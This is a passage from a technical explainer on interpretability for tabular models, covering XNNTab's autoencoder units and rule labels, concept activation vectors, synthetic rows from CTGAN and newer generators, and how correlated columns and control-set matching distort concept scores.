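Here M is a matrix of learned weights, b is a list of learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The autoencoder reconstructs the activations as Mᵀu, where Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns swapped. Training penalises reconstruction errors and large values of u, so it pushes units that aren't needed for a given row of the table towards zero.

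Next, the researchers freeze everything except the network's final weights, W, and retrain those to predict from the reconstruction. The score for each class is then

score = W(Mᵀu) = (WMᵀ)u

so each unit has one fixed weight per class. For example, suppose a layer has two activations, which the final weights multiply by 3 and −1. A unit whose row in M is (0.6, 0.8) has the weight 3 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 1, so if its activation is 2, it adds 2 to the score. The sum is exact, whereas an explanation from a copy of the model, such as ConceptDistil's, only approximates the original score.

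Elhadri and colleagues compared XNNTab with other models on seven public datasets. The measure is macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the classes, which gives rare classes as much weight as common ones:

| Dataset | XNNTab | Ordinary network | XGBoost | Decision tree | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.795 | 0.796 | 0.815 | 0.787 | 0.782 |
| Bank customers leaving | 0.752 | 0.751 | 0.750 | 0.735 | 0.601 |
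| Credit risk | 0.700 | 0.693 | 0.716 | 0.645 | 0.701 |
| Spam | 0.948 | 0.945 | 0.957 | 0.915 | 0.921 |
| Forest cover | 0.878 | 0.870 | 0.942 | 0.844 | 0.476 |
| Hand gestures | 0.634 | 0.632 | 0.638 | 0.448 | 0.224 |
| Cars | 0.955 | 0.955 | 0.974 | 0.932 | 0.358 |

Adding the autoencoder hardly reduced accuracy on any dataset. XNNTab's advantage over readable models is large for hand gestures, but on Adult it beats a single decision tree by only 0.008, so someone who wants a readable model of that table gains little from using XNNTab instead.

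Among newer neural networks, XNNTab had an accuracy of 85.0% on Adult, against 84.8% for TabNet and 87.4% for InterpreTabNet. Small differences mean little, because the figures for the other networks come from their own papers or later comparisons, which divided the data differently. The researchers suggest adding autoencoders to other networks for tables, and pretrained models such as TabPFN are obvious candidates.

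### Rules as names for units

In XNNTab, a program proposes the names. For each unit, it collects the training rows that activate the unit most and searches for a short rule that describes them. These are five of the units for Adult:

| Unit | Rows that strongly activate it | Rule | Rows the rule covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 15,294 | Not married, education level below 13, capital gain at most $8,028 | 76% |
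| 45 | 3,975 | Not married, age at most 22.5, at most 32.5 hours a week | 38% |
| 5 | 1,758 | Age at most 20.5, at most 24.5 hours a week | 43% |
| 63 | 978 | Female, age at most 18.5, at most 24.5 hours a week | 24% |
| 18 | 226 | Position in the household is not "other relative", capital gain above $26,532 | 82% |

The rules are easy to understand. Education level 13 is a bachelor's degree, so unit 40 seems to represent unmarried people without a degree or a large capital gain. Unit 45 comes close to "early in a career".

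However, the rule for unit 45 describes only 1,516 of the 3,975 people who strongly activate it, and the rule for unit 63 only 236 of 978. Unit 63 still contributes to the scores of the other 742 people. If one of them is a 20-year-old man, an explanation made from the rules would attribute part of his score to his being a woman of 18 or younger. The predictions are a linear combination of activations, although Elhadri and colleagues describe them as a linear combination of rules. An activation can take any value from zero upwards, while a rule is either true or false for a row.

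The low coverage results partly from how the program chooses rules. The researchers set the minimum precision to 1, so every row a rule selects must belong to the unit's group, but they accepted rules that covered as little as 20% of the group. This favours narrow rules with odd exceptions. One rule requires a capital gain above $26,532, more than 18 hours of work a week, and an occupation other than farming or fishing. The main idea is clearly "very large capital gain", and the other conditions probably exclude a few stray rows. If the researchers allowed a few errors, the program could probably find simpler rules that cover more of each group.

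No single setting gave every unit a rule. Some units never became active, and others were active but had no rule that met the requirements. Because every active unit contributes to the prediction, part of a score can come from units with no description. The researchers call the model fully interpretable but list the missing rules among its limitations.

The method seems to work best when few units are active. On the spam data, an average of 3.3 units are active per email, and some of their rules are easy to name. One describes emails with many exclamation marks, many dollar signs and a run of more than 42 capital letters, though it covers only 40% of the emails that strongly activate its unit. On Adult, an average of 28.7 of the 64 units are active per person, so a complete explanation of one prediction would involve about 29 units, twice the number of columns in the table.

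Many of those units also seem to be near-duplicates. Three of them have rules for unmarried people with limited education, with age limits of 31.5, 34.5 and 37.5. Three others have rules for capital gains above roughly $15,000. A reader might give each set one name, such as "young, single and less educated", and add up its units' contributions. Elhadri and colleagues suggest pruning or merging units in future work, which would shorten the explanations but would not establish how much of each merged unit the name covers.

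## Should the example rows be real or generated?

An analyst who wants a CAV for a concept needs rows that have the concept and rows that lack it, whether the concept comes from a rule, an expert's list or a cluster. The analyst can take these rows from the table or generate them with a program. Pendyala and Choi tried both and argue that generated rows can replace real ones when there are too few real ones.

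### Why rows are harder to make up than pictures

A person can paint stripes onto an object in a picture, but a row for "age < 25" also needs plausible values in every other column. For example, changing the age from 61 to 19 in an invented census row for a widowed clerk who works 38 hours a week satisfies the condition, but very few 19-year-olds are widowed clerks. Marital status, occupation and hours would also have to change, to a combination found among real 19-year-olds.

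Let D(r) be the probability of a row r in the population behind the table. The examples of "age < 25" should then follow the distribution

A(r) = D(r | age < 25) = D(r) / P(age < 25)

for rows with an age under 25, and A(r) is zero for all others. This is the joint distribution of all the columns, restricted to young people. The control rows should follow the same distribution restricted to people aged 25 or over.

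Real rows with an age under 25 are already a sample from A, so there is no need to generate rows if the table contains enough young people. A few dozen examples can be enough for a CAV, and even a concept that applies to only 1% of the people in Adult has about 490 rows.

### Two procedures with CTGAN

Pendyala and Choi generated rows with CTGAN, a model designed for tables and introduced in *Modeling Tabular Data using Conditional GAN* (Xu, Skoularidou and colleagues, 2019). CTGAN trains two neural networks together. One turns random numbers into rows, and the other classifies rows as real or generated. The first learns to produce rows that the second classifies as real, which makes the generated rows more realistic.

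A generator trained this way may never produce rare categories, because omitting them adds little to its loss. CTGAN therefore picks a category from one column, choosing rare ones more often than they occur in the table, and trains the generator to produce a row with that category. A user can later request rows with "education = Doctorate" in the same way, but not rows in a numeric range such as "age < 25".

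For ranges and other conditions, Pendyala and Choi describe two procedures. In the first, the analyst trains one CTGAN on the real rows with an age under 25 and another on the remaining rows, then samples from each. In the second, the analyst trains a single CTGAN on the whole table, generates many rows and sorts them by whether they meet the condition.

The first procedure needs two generators for every concept, so five concepts take ten. It also trains the generator for a rare concept on very few rows. The second needs only one generator but discards most of its output when a concept is rare. If 1% of the generated people have a doctorate, getting 500 examples of doctorate holders requires generating about 50,000 rows.

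With a perfect generator, both procedures would produce the same distribution. Pendyala and Choi treat sampling from CTGAN as equivalent to sampling from the real population, which is a strong assumption. They don't report which procedure they used in their experiments.

### An artificial table with a known answer

Pendyala and Choi explained TabNet, which makes each prediction in several steps, by computing a CAV from the activations at each step. Their first table was artificial, with a million training rows and 100,000 test rows. A row's class depends only on the first two columns, X₁ and X₂. It is class 0 if they have the same sign and class 1 if their signs differ. In this pattern, known as exclusive or (XOR), neither column predicts the class by itself.

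They defined six concepts, and the scores for class 1 came out as intended:

| Concept | Intended effect on class 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ > 0 AND X₂ < 0 | Raises its score | Positive |
| X₁ < 0 AND X₂ > 0 | Raises its score | Positive |
| X₁ > 0 AND X₂ > 0 | Lowers its score | Negative |
| X₁ < 0 AND X₂ < 0 | Lowers its score | Negative |
| X₅ > 0 | None | No usable CAV |
| X₁₀ < 0 | None | No usable CAV |

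The signs were reversed for class 0. The linear classifiers for the two irrelevant concepts did no better than guessing, so the statistical test excluded those concepts. This is a useful control because a method that found an effect for every concept would have scored these two as well.

However, the four relevant concepts are an easy case. Each covers about half of a class, so a network that has learned to separate the classes has already learned most of what it needs to separate the concept from its control set. By contrast, a concept such as "young" is not part of the definition of a high income.

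The scores can be negative because Pendyala and Choi average the sensitivities instead of counting the positive ones. An average is neutral at 0 rather than 0.5 and has no fixed limits. Its size depends on the scale of the activations. If a layer's activations were ten times as large and the rest of the network compensated to keep the predictions the same, the gradients and their averages would be a tenth as large. Between TabNet's steps, we can therefore compare the signs of the scores and the order of the concepts within each step, but not the sizes of the scores.

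### Four sources of census examples

The second table was Adult. Pendyala and Choi chose five concepts and ranked them by the share of people with low incomes in the training data. From highest to lowest, they were being under 25, coming from Mexico, being female, coming from India and having a doctorate. They then trained CAVs on examples from four sources and computed all the scores on the same test data:

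| Source of the examples | Result |
|---|---|
| TabNet's training rows | Scores follow the order of the income shares |
| Test rows | Same order |
| Rows from CTGAN | Same order |
| Rows with every column drawn uniformly | Classifier accuracy varies widely at every step, so the CAVs are unreliable |

The agreement between real and CTGAN rows is encouraging, but ranking five concepts is a coarse test. The generated rows could give the wrong size for every effect and still produce the right order. The result is also weak evidence that CTGAN would work when real data is scarce, because Adult has tens of thousands of rows to train the generator on, while a hospital might have only 300 patients. The order of the scores also does not prove that TabNet relies on the concepts themselves, because each group differs from its control set in other columns too.

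### Why the uniform rows failed

For the uniform rows, Pendyala and Choi drew each numeric value from between the column's minimum and maximum, and gave every category the same chance. They drew each column independently, which produces many impossible people. Adult records education twice, as one of 16 labels and as a number from 1 to 16, and each label has exactly one correct number. The two match in one row out of 16, so about 94% of the rows have contradictory education values.

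TabNet was not trained on rows like the uniform ones, so its training did not determine how its activations should respond to them. The concept is also harder to detect in these rows, because people under 25 differ from older people only in age and the other columns add noise. In real data, the two groups differ in marital status, working hours and occupation as well, which helps a classifier separate them.

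None of this happens when columns are independent. The probability of a row is then the product of the probabilities of its values:

P(x₁, x₂, …) = P(x₁) × P(x₂) × …

The columns of the XOR table are independent, so drawing them separately cannot break any links between them. Pendyala and Choi therefore expected uniform values to work there. They replaced the values in the columns that the concepts refer to with uniform ones and got almost identical results.

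This fits their explanation but doesn't fully isolate the cause, because uniform sampling of Adult both breaks the links between columns and distorts each column's distribution. For example, most people in the table have no capital gains, while the uniform rows average about $50,000. In the XOR check, only the concept columns changed. A cleaner test would shuffle each census column separately, which breaks the links between columns but keeps each column's distribution.

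### A fairness measure based on the scores

Pendyala and Choi also use the average sensitivity, T, to measure fairness. They train one CAV for "female" and one for "male", and call the network fair at a layer if, for every class,

|T(female) − T(male)| = 0

In Adult, everyone who is not in one group is in the other. The two CAVs therefore use the same two sets of rows with their roles swapped, and should ideally point in opposite directions. Every sensitivity to "male" is then the sensitivity to "female" with its sign reversed, so T(male) = −T(female) and

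|T(female) − T(male)| = 2 × |T(female)|

The condition reduces to zero average sensitivity to "female". The second CAV adds nothing to the definition, but it can serve as a check. If the two vectors are far from opposite, at least one is unreliable.

An average sensitivity of zero can hide large effects that cancel out. If the sensitivity is 0.5 for half the people in a class and −0.5 for the other half, the average is zero and the network counts as fair, even though a step towards "female" changes every score.

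A second version of the definition requires the average angle between the gradient and the CAV to be 90 degrees. Pendyala and Choi present it as a rewriting of the first, but the two can give different results because an angle ignores the length of the gradient. For example, two people could have gradients of length 1 and 3 at angles of 60 and 120 degrees to the CAV. The average angle is 90 degrees, which satisfies the second version, but the sensitivities are 0.5 and −1.5, and their average of −0.5 does not satisfy the first.

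A test of the measure compared it with demographic parity, which requires a model to predict high incomes equally often for women and men. The test used TabNets, each trained on a version of the data altered to have a different gap between the sexes. When a network predicted high incomes much less often for women, the score was strongly negative for "female" and strongly positive for "male". The difference between the two scores shrank towards zero as the gap in predictions closed.

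The two measures moved together for one attribute of one table. Anyone with the model's predictions can compute the gap without CAVs, so the concept measure is mainly useful for finding the layer where a bias appears.

### What generated rows can add

A generator learns about a group only from the real rows in its training data, so filtering its output cannot add information about that group. Suppose a table has 100 real examples of a concept, and an activation has a standard deviation of σ among people who fit the concept. The average over the 100 rows is typically off by σ/√100 = 0.1σ. If a generator reproduces that average exactly and we repeatedly draw 10,000 rows from it, the averages of the draws will differ by only about σ/√10,000 = 0.01σ. That looks ten times as precise, but the averages all lie close to the original one, which is still off by 0.1σ. CAVs trained on these draws would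 agree closely with one another and share the same error.

More control rows help, but tables usually have enough real ones. Wenkmann and Garreau proved that, for a fixed concept set, the variance of a CAV falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random control rows. Their experiments confirmed this, including on the Adult dataset with real rows. The original TCAV score often did not stabilize in the same way, because sensitivities near zero can switch sign after a tiny change in the CAV. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend averaging the score over several runs with modest control sets. Neither averaging nor adding control rows makes up for a concept set that is too small.

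A generator trained on the whole table can make some use of related rows. To produce a 24-year-old with a doctorate, for example, it can draw on what it learned from 28-year-old doctorate holders and other 24-year-olds. This may give better examples than five real rows would, but it relies on young doctorate holders resembling a blend of the two groups, and the table has too few of them to confirm that.

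Generators are often weakest on rare groups, where an analyst would most want generated rows. *TailBooster* (2026) describes how a generator asked for a rare class has too little data to learn from and often returns poor or nearly identical rows. *Generating High-quality Privacy-preserving Synthetic Data* (2026) mentions the same weakness in CTGAN, particularly for rare categories, despite CTGAN's special training. According to the review *Harnessing Synthetic Data from Generative AI for Statistical Inference* (2026), a generator that fails to capture the dependencies between columns produces artifacts that make later analysis worse, without increasing the effective sample size.

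### How well generators preserve links between columns

Generators have improved since CTGAN. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring the Dependency Gap*, tested how easily a boosted-tree classifier can tell generated rows from real ones. The ideal AUC here is 0.5, because the classifier can then only guess. Zhang also trained income classifiers on the generated rows and measured their F1 score for high earners on real people. These are the results for Adult:

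| Rows | AUC of the detector | F1 for high earners |
|---|---|---|
| Each column sampled separately from its real values | 0.991 | 0.102 |
| TabbyFlow, a recent generator | 0.607 | 0.663 |
| Other real rows | 0.503 | 0.709 |

The rows in the first line are less extreme than the uniform ones because each column keeps its real distribution. The detector still recognised nearly all of them. This supports the view that breaking the links between columns is enough to make rows very unlike real ones, although Zhang did not compute CAVs.

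TabbyFlow's rows are much closer to real ones but can still be told apart from them. Zhang shuffled columns before the comparison and estimated that faulty links between columns account for about half of TabbyFlow's excess over 0.5. TabDiff, a different type of generator, had a similar deficit. Giving TabbyFlow 16 times as many weights did not close the gap. Zhang tentatively attributes the deficit to the training of both generators, which scores each column separately and never the row as a whole.

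A common quality check, which uses a linear classifier to detect generated rows, does not detect missing relationships between columns. It gave the separately sampled columns a realism score of 0.998 out of 1, so an analyst who relied on it could approve rows in which age has no connection with marital status.

Jiang, Simidjievski and Jamnik (2025), in *TabStruct*, compared 13 generators on 29 datasets. For each column in turn, they trained models to predict it from the others, using either generated or real rows, and tested them on real rows. If a generator preserves the links between columns, its rows should be almost as good for this as real ones. The table shows seven of the generators on the 23 real-world datasets, with scores rescaled so that the best methods come close to 1 and the worst close to 0:

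| Generator | How it makes a row | Predicting the outcome | Predicting every column |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMOTE | Interpolates between similar real rows | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| CTGAN | Turns random numbers into a row, trained against a detector | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| TVAE | Compresses rows to a few numbers and learns to expand such numbers into rows | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| TabDDPM | Starts from noise and removes it step by step | 0.27 | 0.72 |
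| TabSyn | Removes noise from a compressed row, then expands it | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| TabDiff | Removes noise from numbers and categories together | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| GReaT | Writes the row as text with a language model | 0.23 | 0.20 |

CTGAN was among the worst at preserving relationships across the whole table, but it preserved those with the outcome column fairly well. That may be why its rows gave the right order on Adult, where the order depends on how each group's characteristics relate to income, the outcome. Anyone repeating the experiment today would have good reason to use TabDiff or TabSyn instead.

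### Impossible rows

Some links between columns allow no exceptions, and a good average score can hide violations. *Synthesis Without Training* (Zhao, Raheem and colleagues, 2026) counted the generated Adult rows in which the education label did not match the education number. The mismatch occurred in 61.1% of TabTreeFormer's rows, 0.19% of TabDiff's and 0.009% of REaLTabFormer's, or about three rows out of 32,561. Yet TabTreeFormer scored 0.972 for preserving relations between pairs of columns, almost the same as TabDiff's 0.973. If an analyst filtered TabTreeFormer's output for "education = Doctorate", many of the examples could have the number for a high-school diploma, and the CAV would reflect a group that does not exist.

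Medical tables have many such rules. *Evaluating quality in synthetic data generation for large tabular health datasets* (2026) reports that all seven generators tested on a German cancer dataset produced invalid pairs of values, even after careful tuning. The checks compared diagnosis codes with columns such as sex and age group, so an invalid pair could be, for example, a female patient with a prostate cancer diagnosis.

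Programs can enforce rules that someone has written down. *Beyond the convexity assumption* (2025) adds a layer to existing generators that forces every row to satisfy given constraints, such as a minimum house price in certain postcodes. *Dependency-aware synthetic tabular data generation* (2025) generates the independent columns first, then fills in the dependent ones from known relations. Zhao and colleagues had a language model propose rules from a statistical summary of the table, checked them against the real rows, and wrote them into a program that generates data. None of the rows it generated for the Adult dataset had mismatched education values.

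But obeying the rules did not make the rows realistic in other ways. The program scored 0.858 for relations between pairs of columns, the lowest of the four methods. No strict rule forbids a 19-year-old widowed clerk, so a generator has to learn how rare such people are.

Privacy is probably the best reason to use generated rows. A hospital may not be legally allowed to give an outside auditor its patients' records, and generated rows would let the auditor define and test concepts without them. Generation doesn't guarantee privacy, though, because CTGAN and TVAE sometimes produce rows very close to real training records. If a concept is already defined, the hospital could instead train the CAV on real rows itself and give the auditor only the vector.

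## What does a concept score mean when columns are correlated?

A model that uses marital status but ignores age can still get a high TCAV score for "under 25", because young people in the Adult dataset are less likely to be married. Whether this happens depends on how the analyst computes the concept vector, as a two-column example shows.

### A model that ignores the concept

Suppose x₁ is a person's age and x₂ is their years of work experience, both rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The columns are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.8. The concept is "older than average" (x₁ > 0), and the control set is everyone else. The model's score is x₂, so the model ignores age. If we take the input as the layer, the gradient is (0, 1) for every person.

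The simplest CAV is the difference between the means of the two sets. Mean age is √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 in the concept set and −0.80 in the control set. Because of the correlation, mean experience is 0.8 times as far from zero, at 0.64 and −0.64. The difference is (1.60, 1.28), which is proportional to (1, 0.8). Dividing it by its length gives the CAV and the sensitivity:

v = (0.78, 0.62)

S = 0 × 0.78 + 1 × 0.62 = 0.62

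Every person has this sensitivity, so the TCAV score is 1, although the model ignores age.

The other common way to get a CAV is to train a linear classifier. The true boundary between the sets is the line x₁ = 0, and a classifier that finds it gives v = (1, 0) and a sensitivity of 0. A least-squares classifier finds it by multiplying the difference of means by the inverse of the columns' covariance matrix. This removes the part of each column's difference that the other column accounts for:

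(1/0.36) × (1 − 0.8 × 0.8, 0.8 − 0.8 × 1) = (1, 0)

The explanation changes from "raises everyone's score" to "no effect", although the table, the concept and the model are the same, because the two vectors measure different things in this example. The difference of means measures the association between age and the score. Older people score 1.28 higher on average because they have more experience. When the model is linear, the sensitivity along the difference of means is exactly this gap divided by the distance between the means, so an analyst could learn as much by comparing the average predictions for the two groups, without any CAV. The classifier's vector measures whether the model uses age itself, by showing what would happen to the score if age changed while experience stayed the same.

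The TCAV score also does not reflect the strength of an association. With a correlation of ρ, the sensitivity along the difference of means is ρ/√(1 + ρ²). A correlation of 0.1 gives a sensitivity of only 0.10 but a TCAV score of 1, and a correlation of −0.1 gives a score of 0.

### Classifiers between the two extremes

Most classifiers that analysts use for CAVs include a penalty on large weights. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, showed that a least-squares classifier with a heavy penalty gives nearly the same direction as the difference of means. In the example above, a penalty of λ gives a vector proportional to (0.36 + λ, 0.8λ):

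| Penalty λ | Direction of the CAV | Sensitivity | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | (1, 0.02) | 0.02 | 1 |
| 0.1 | (1, 0.17) | 0.17 | 1 |
| 1 | (1, 0.59) | 0.51 | 1 |
| 10 | (1, 0.77) | 0.61 | 1 |
| Difference of means | (1, 0.80) | 0.62 | 1 |

Even the smallest penalty moves the TCAV score from 0 to 1. The 0 in the first row is also misleading, because it would normally mean that the concept lowers everyone's score, but here it only means that no sensitivity is above zero.

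Wenkmann and Garreau found that different fitting methods gave very similar CAVs in their experiments, which included the Adult dataset. If the CAVs from penalised classifiers resemble the difference of means, their scores will also mostly reflect association.

Fitting a classifier with no penalty helps only if the layer keeps age separate from experience. A network that can make its predictions without age may discard it in an early layer. Suppose the next layer has a single activation, equal to experience (x₂). Every CAV in that layer must point along x₂, so the sensitivity is 1 however the analyst fits the vector. The usual accuracy check would not reveal the problem, because a classifier using only experience correctly predicts whether someone is older than average in 80% of cases (½ + arcsin(0.8)/π).

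### Where the difference of means does better

A classifier can also go wrong by giving weight to a column that is unrelated to the concept. Suppose an infection raises a blood reading by 1, and the laboratory machine adds a random calibration error e. The table records the reading and the error in separate columns:

x₁ = infection + e

x₂ = e

Infected and healthy patients have the same average calibration error, so the difference of means is (1, 0). The best classifier subtracts the error from the reading, which recovers the infection exactly, so its vector is (0.71, −0.71). If a model's score is just the calibration error, x₂, infected and healthy patients get the same average score, and the difference of means correctly gives a sensitivity of 0. The classifier's vector gives a sensitivity of −0.71 for every patient and therefore a TCAV score of 0, which wrongly suggests that infection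 lowers every patient's score.

Statisticians call a column like x₂ a suppressor because it is unrelated to the target but improves prediction by cancelling noise in another column. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) shows mathematically that many common explanation methods, including plain gradients, give suppressors some importance. The best classifier can give the suppressor more than twice the weight of the informative column.

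In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) found the same problem with CAVs. In a two-dimensional test, they varied the direction of the noise for a model that was insensitive to the concept. The model's sensitivity along the difference of means stayed at zero, but its sensitivity along the classifier's vector changed with the noise. They also tested image networks on artificial birds, where a single part, such as the wing or beak, determined each class. The difference of means gave the strongest possible TCAV scores for these parts in all three networks, while the classifiers' vectors did so in only one.

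Units also affect the direction of the classifier's vector. When Pahde and colleagues multiplied the coordinate that carried the concept by 1,000, the vector turned away from that coordinate. Standardising the activations before training helps, but they write that analysts commonly skip this step.

They recommend the difference of means for measuring sensitivity and a classifier for detecting whether a concept is present. In tables, however, the difference of means includes every column correlated with the concept, such as work experience, and averages out only the unrelated ones, such as the calibration error. Wenkmann and Garreau also recommend it because it gives stable vectors with little computation, but a stable vector can still reflect correlated columns as well as the concept. Since it takes so little computation, an analyst can calculate it alongside a classifier's vector. If the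 two vectors give different sensitivities, other columns are affecting at least one of them.

### Concepts in intensive care records

Mincu, Baur and colleagues (2020), in *Concept-based model explanations for Electronic Health Records*, handled correlated columns by choosing the control set carefully. They used the intensive care records of 47,296 adults, with one row for each hour of a patient's stay and 70,770 columns for drugs, laboratory tests, vital signs and other data. A recurrent network, which processes the hours in order and carries information forward, predicted whether a patient would develop acute kidney injury within 48 hours, with an AUC of 0.798. Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function that doctors grade from stage 1 to stage 3.

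With so many columns, rankings of individual columns were hard to use. Mincu and colleagues ranked them by two methods, and the two top-15 lists shared only urea nitrogen and creatinine. Doctors use creatinine to diagnose kidney injury, so its high rank doesn't help them find a cause they could treat. The top column in one list recorded the use of a warming blanket.

The researchers defined four concepts with clinical rules:

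| Concept | Concept set | Control set |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney injury | Normal kidney function, then stage 2 injury | No kidney injury |
| Anti-inflammatory drugs | Normal function, then one of these drugs, then injury | Normal function, then injury without these drugs |
| Antibiotics | As above, with antibiotics | As above, without antibiotics |
| Sex | Women who developed kidney injury | Men who developed kidney injury |

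The kidney injury concept is deliberately circular, because it nearly repeats what the network predicts. If the method had failed on it, the other results would have meant little. The anti-inflammatory drugs, such as naproxen, can harm the kidneys. Antibiotics stand in for bacterial infection, which can lead to sepsis, another cause of kidney injury. The researchers included sex, which was not among the network's inputs, because an earlier model of the same design had performed worse for women.

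For each concept, control patients were chosen to resemble the concept patients in age, sex, length of stay, time from admission to injury, and whether they died in hospital. A linear classifier was then trained on the network's activations at several hours of each patient's stay. A classifier counted as significant only if it did better than classifiers trained on shuffled labels.

### What the vectors showed

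These are the results for activations from the last 24 hours before the injury:

| Concept | Classifier accuracy in layers 1, 2 and 3 | Effect on the predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney injury | 89%, 82%, 76% | Raises it |
| Anti-inflammatory drugs | 80%, 66%, 60% | Small and unclear |
| Antibiotics | 61%, 65%, 63% | Some influence |
| Sex | 49%, 50%, 51% | No usable CAV |

The result for kidney injury is what we would expect from a circular concept. How well its vector worked at other times depended on the hours used for training. A classifier trained only on the hour of the injury was 81% to 91% accurate for that hour, but only about 30% accurate across all the hours of new patients with kidney injury.

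For the anti-inflammatory drugs, accuracy fell from 80% in the first layer to 60% in the third. Prescriptions are among the inputs, so the first layer can easily distinguish patients who took the drugs. The later layers seem to keep less of this information.

Mincu and colleagues also measured how far a patient's activations had moved in the direction of each CAV over the previous 24 hours. For the anti-inflammatory drugs, this movement was slightly greater just before the injury than when the patient took the drug. But patients who had not taken the drugs reached similar values just before their injuries, so the anti-inflammatory vector may partly represent failing kidneys in general. In one example patient who took antibiotics, the activations moved towards the antibiotics vector close to the injury rather than when treatment started. The researchers interpret this as evidence that the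 vector does more than detect a prescription. It is also consistent with the vector partly tracking kidney injury.

The validation used artificial data in which two concepts affected separate sets of columns. As intended, each prediction was sensitive only to its own concept. But the two concepts were statistically independent, so the test doesn't show whether the method can separate correlated ones.

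### Why a null result is inconclusive

The classifiers for sex were 47% to 59% accurate across all the versions that Mincu and colleagues tried, and none was significant. They warn against concluding from this that the network does not use sex, because the patients may have been too varied or the chosen hours may have missed the relevant differences.

The sample was also small. The classifiers used 500 hours from each sex, at about ten hours per patient, which suggests about 50 women and 50 men. With 100 independent patients, chance typically shifts accuracy by about 5 percentage points, so the classifiers could easily miss a weak trace of sex.

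All these patients also developed kidney injury. If the network's activations mainly represent risk, they may be similar for women and men who are about to become ill, even if the network distinguishes the sexes among healthier patients. Finally, the network could combine signs of sex with a creatinine value in a way that a linear classifier's flat boundary misses.

The network performed about equally well for both sexes, but that also does not show whether it uses sex, because a model can use sex and still be equally accurate for women and men.

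A significant classifier shows that the activations contain information about the concept, but the network may not use that information when it computes the risk. The sensitivity is meant to test whether it does, though it can also reflect a correlated column, as the age example shows.

### What matching fixes

To match patients, Mincu and colleagues expressed each characteristic in standard deviations and added up the differences between two patients. For instance, a control patient who is one standard deviation older than another patient, and whose stay was half a standard deviation shorter, is at a distance of 1.5 from that patient. An algorithm then chose the controls that minimized the total distance.

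In the example with age and experience, we could prevent the false result by pairing each older person with a younger one who has the same experience. The two sets would have the same mean experience, so the difference of means would point along (1, 0). The model's sensitivity to that direction would be 0, which is correct for a model that ignores age. In a layer that contains only experience, the matched sets would have identical activations, so the classifier would do no better than chance and the analyst would discard the CAV.

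Drawing the control set at random does not remove the effect of the correlation between age and experience. The mean of the whole table lies on the straight line between the mean of the concept set and the mean of everyone else, so a random control set gives the same direction, (1, 0.8), apart from sampling error. Repeating the procedure with 500 random control sets would guard against chance differences between the sets, but not against the systematic differences that matching removes. Age and experience are correlated in all 500 sets, so the TCAV score would be close to 1 each time and would easily pass the t-test.

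Matching works only for the characteristics the analyst chooses. Mincu and colleagues matched on five, which leaves tens of thousands of columns that can still differ between the groups. They warn that an overlooked difference could produce a significant CAV.

Good matches can also be rare. Among people whose experience is one standard deviation above average, only 9% are younger than average. The matched sets would contain many unusual people, such as older people with little experience, so the CAV might not describe typical cases.

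### What matching can hide

Suppose a bank's model uses experience as a substitute for age. If an auditor compares older and younger applicants with the same experience, the model appears to treat them alike. Matching on a column is therefore a mistake when testing whether the model uses that column as a substitute for the concept.

Matching on something the concept affects is also risky. A severe infection can lengthen a hospital stay and increase the chance of death. If patients given antibiotics are matched to controls with similar stays and death rates, the two groups may be about equally ill, even if infections usually make patients sicker. The CAV would then leave out part of what makes an infection dangerous.

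Selecting patients by the outcome can reverse a result. Suppose 20% of patients take anti-inflammatory drugs and, independently, 20% have sepsis. For simplicity, suppose also that each of these always leads to kidney injury and that nothing else does. Among patients with kidney injury, everyone who did not take the drugs has sepsis, compared with only 20% of those who did. The difference of means between patients who took the drugs and those who did not is then (1, −0.8) for the columns (drugs, sepsis).

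Suppose a model adds 1 point of risk for the drugs and 1.5 points for sepsis. A step along (1, −0.8) changes the risk by 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, so the sensitivity is negative for every patient. The drugs seem to lower the risk, although the model adds a point for them. This is because the sensitivity compares the drugs with sepsis, the other cause of kidney injury.

Mincu and colleagues' drug concept has the same structure, since everyone in both groups developed kidney injury. They chose this design because patients who take the drugs may have more kidney injuries, so the CAV could otherwise represent the injury instead of the drugs. They describe the result as the effect of the drugs compared with all other causes. The small, unclear sensitivity therefore doesn't show that these drugs have little influence on the network's predictions.

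### Entangled vectors

*Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) calls a CAV entangled when it also represents a second concept. Formally, every example of the second concept must lie further along the vector than every example without it. In practice, the paper compares CAVs by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

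One experiment tested how correlation affects concept scores, using artificial images of coloured and patterned shapes. The network's task was to recognise striped triangles, so colour was irrelevant. When colour and shape were unrelated in the data, only "striped" and "triangle" had consistently high TCAV scores. When triangles were the only shapes that could be red, "red" scored high too.

The network correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained a striped triangle, so Nicolson and colleagues think the network is unlikely to have used colour. They attribute the high score for "red" to its CAV being similar to the one for "triangle". When red and triangle always occurred together, the two CAVs were almost identical.

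In the example with age and experience, the difference of means is proportional to (1, 0.8) for "older than average" and to (0.8, 1) for "more experienced than average". The cosine similarity of these two vectors is 0.98, although the correlation between the columns is only 0.8. For the model that uses only experience, the sensitivities are 0.62 for age and 0.78 for experience, and both TCAV scores are 1. An analyst who compared the CAVs before reading the scores would see that the scores may not separate the two concepts.

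Concepts that exclude each other are negatively entangled. Nicolson and colleagues often found negative similarities between CAVs for different colours, so their vector for "red" also means "not blue" and "not green". Categories within a table column also exclude each other, so a CAV for "married" will partly mean "not divorced" and "not widowed", and a high score could come from the model's treatment of any of these groups.

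The control set can cause entanglement by itself. Nicolson and colleagues trained CAVs for medical signs, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, in a network that detects skin cancer. With random pictures as controls, the classifiers were only 50% to 65% accurate. Using pictures without the sign raised accuracy to 60% to 75%, but the CAVs for regular and irregular vessels became more similar to each other than to the CAV for any other concept. The researchers suspect this happened because both had the same control set, and they concluded that neither choice of controls gave meaningful scores.

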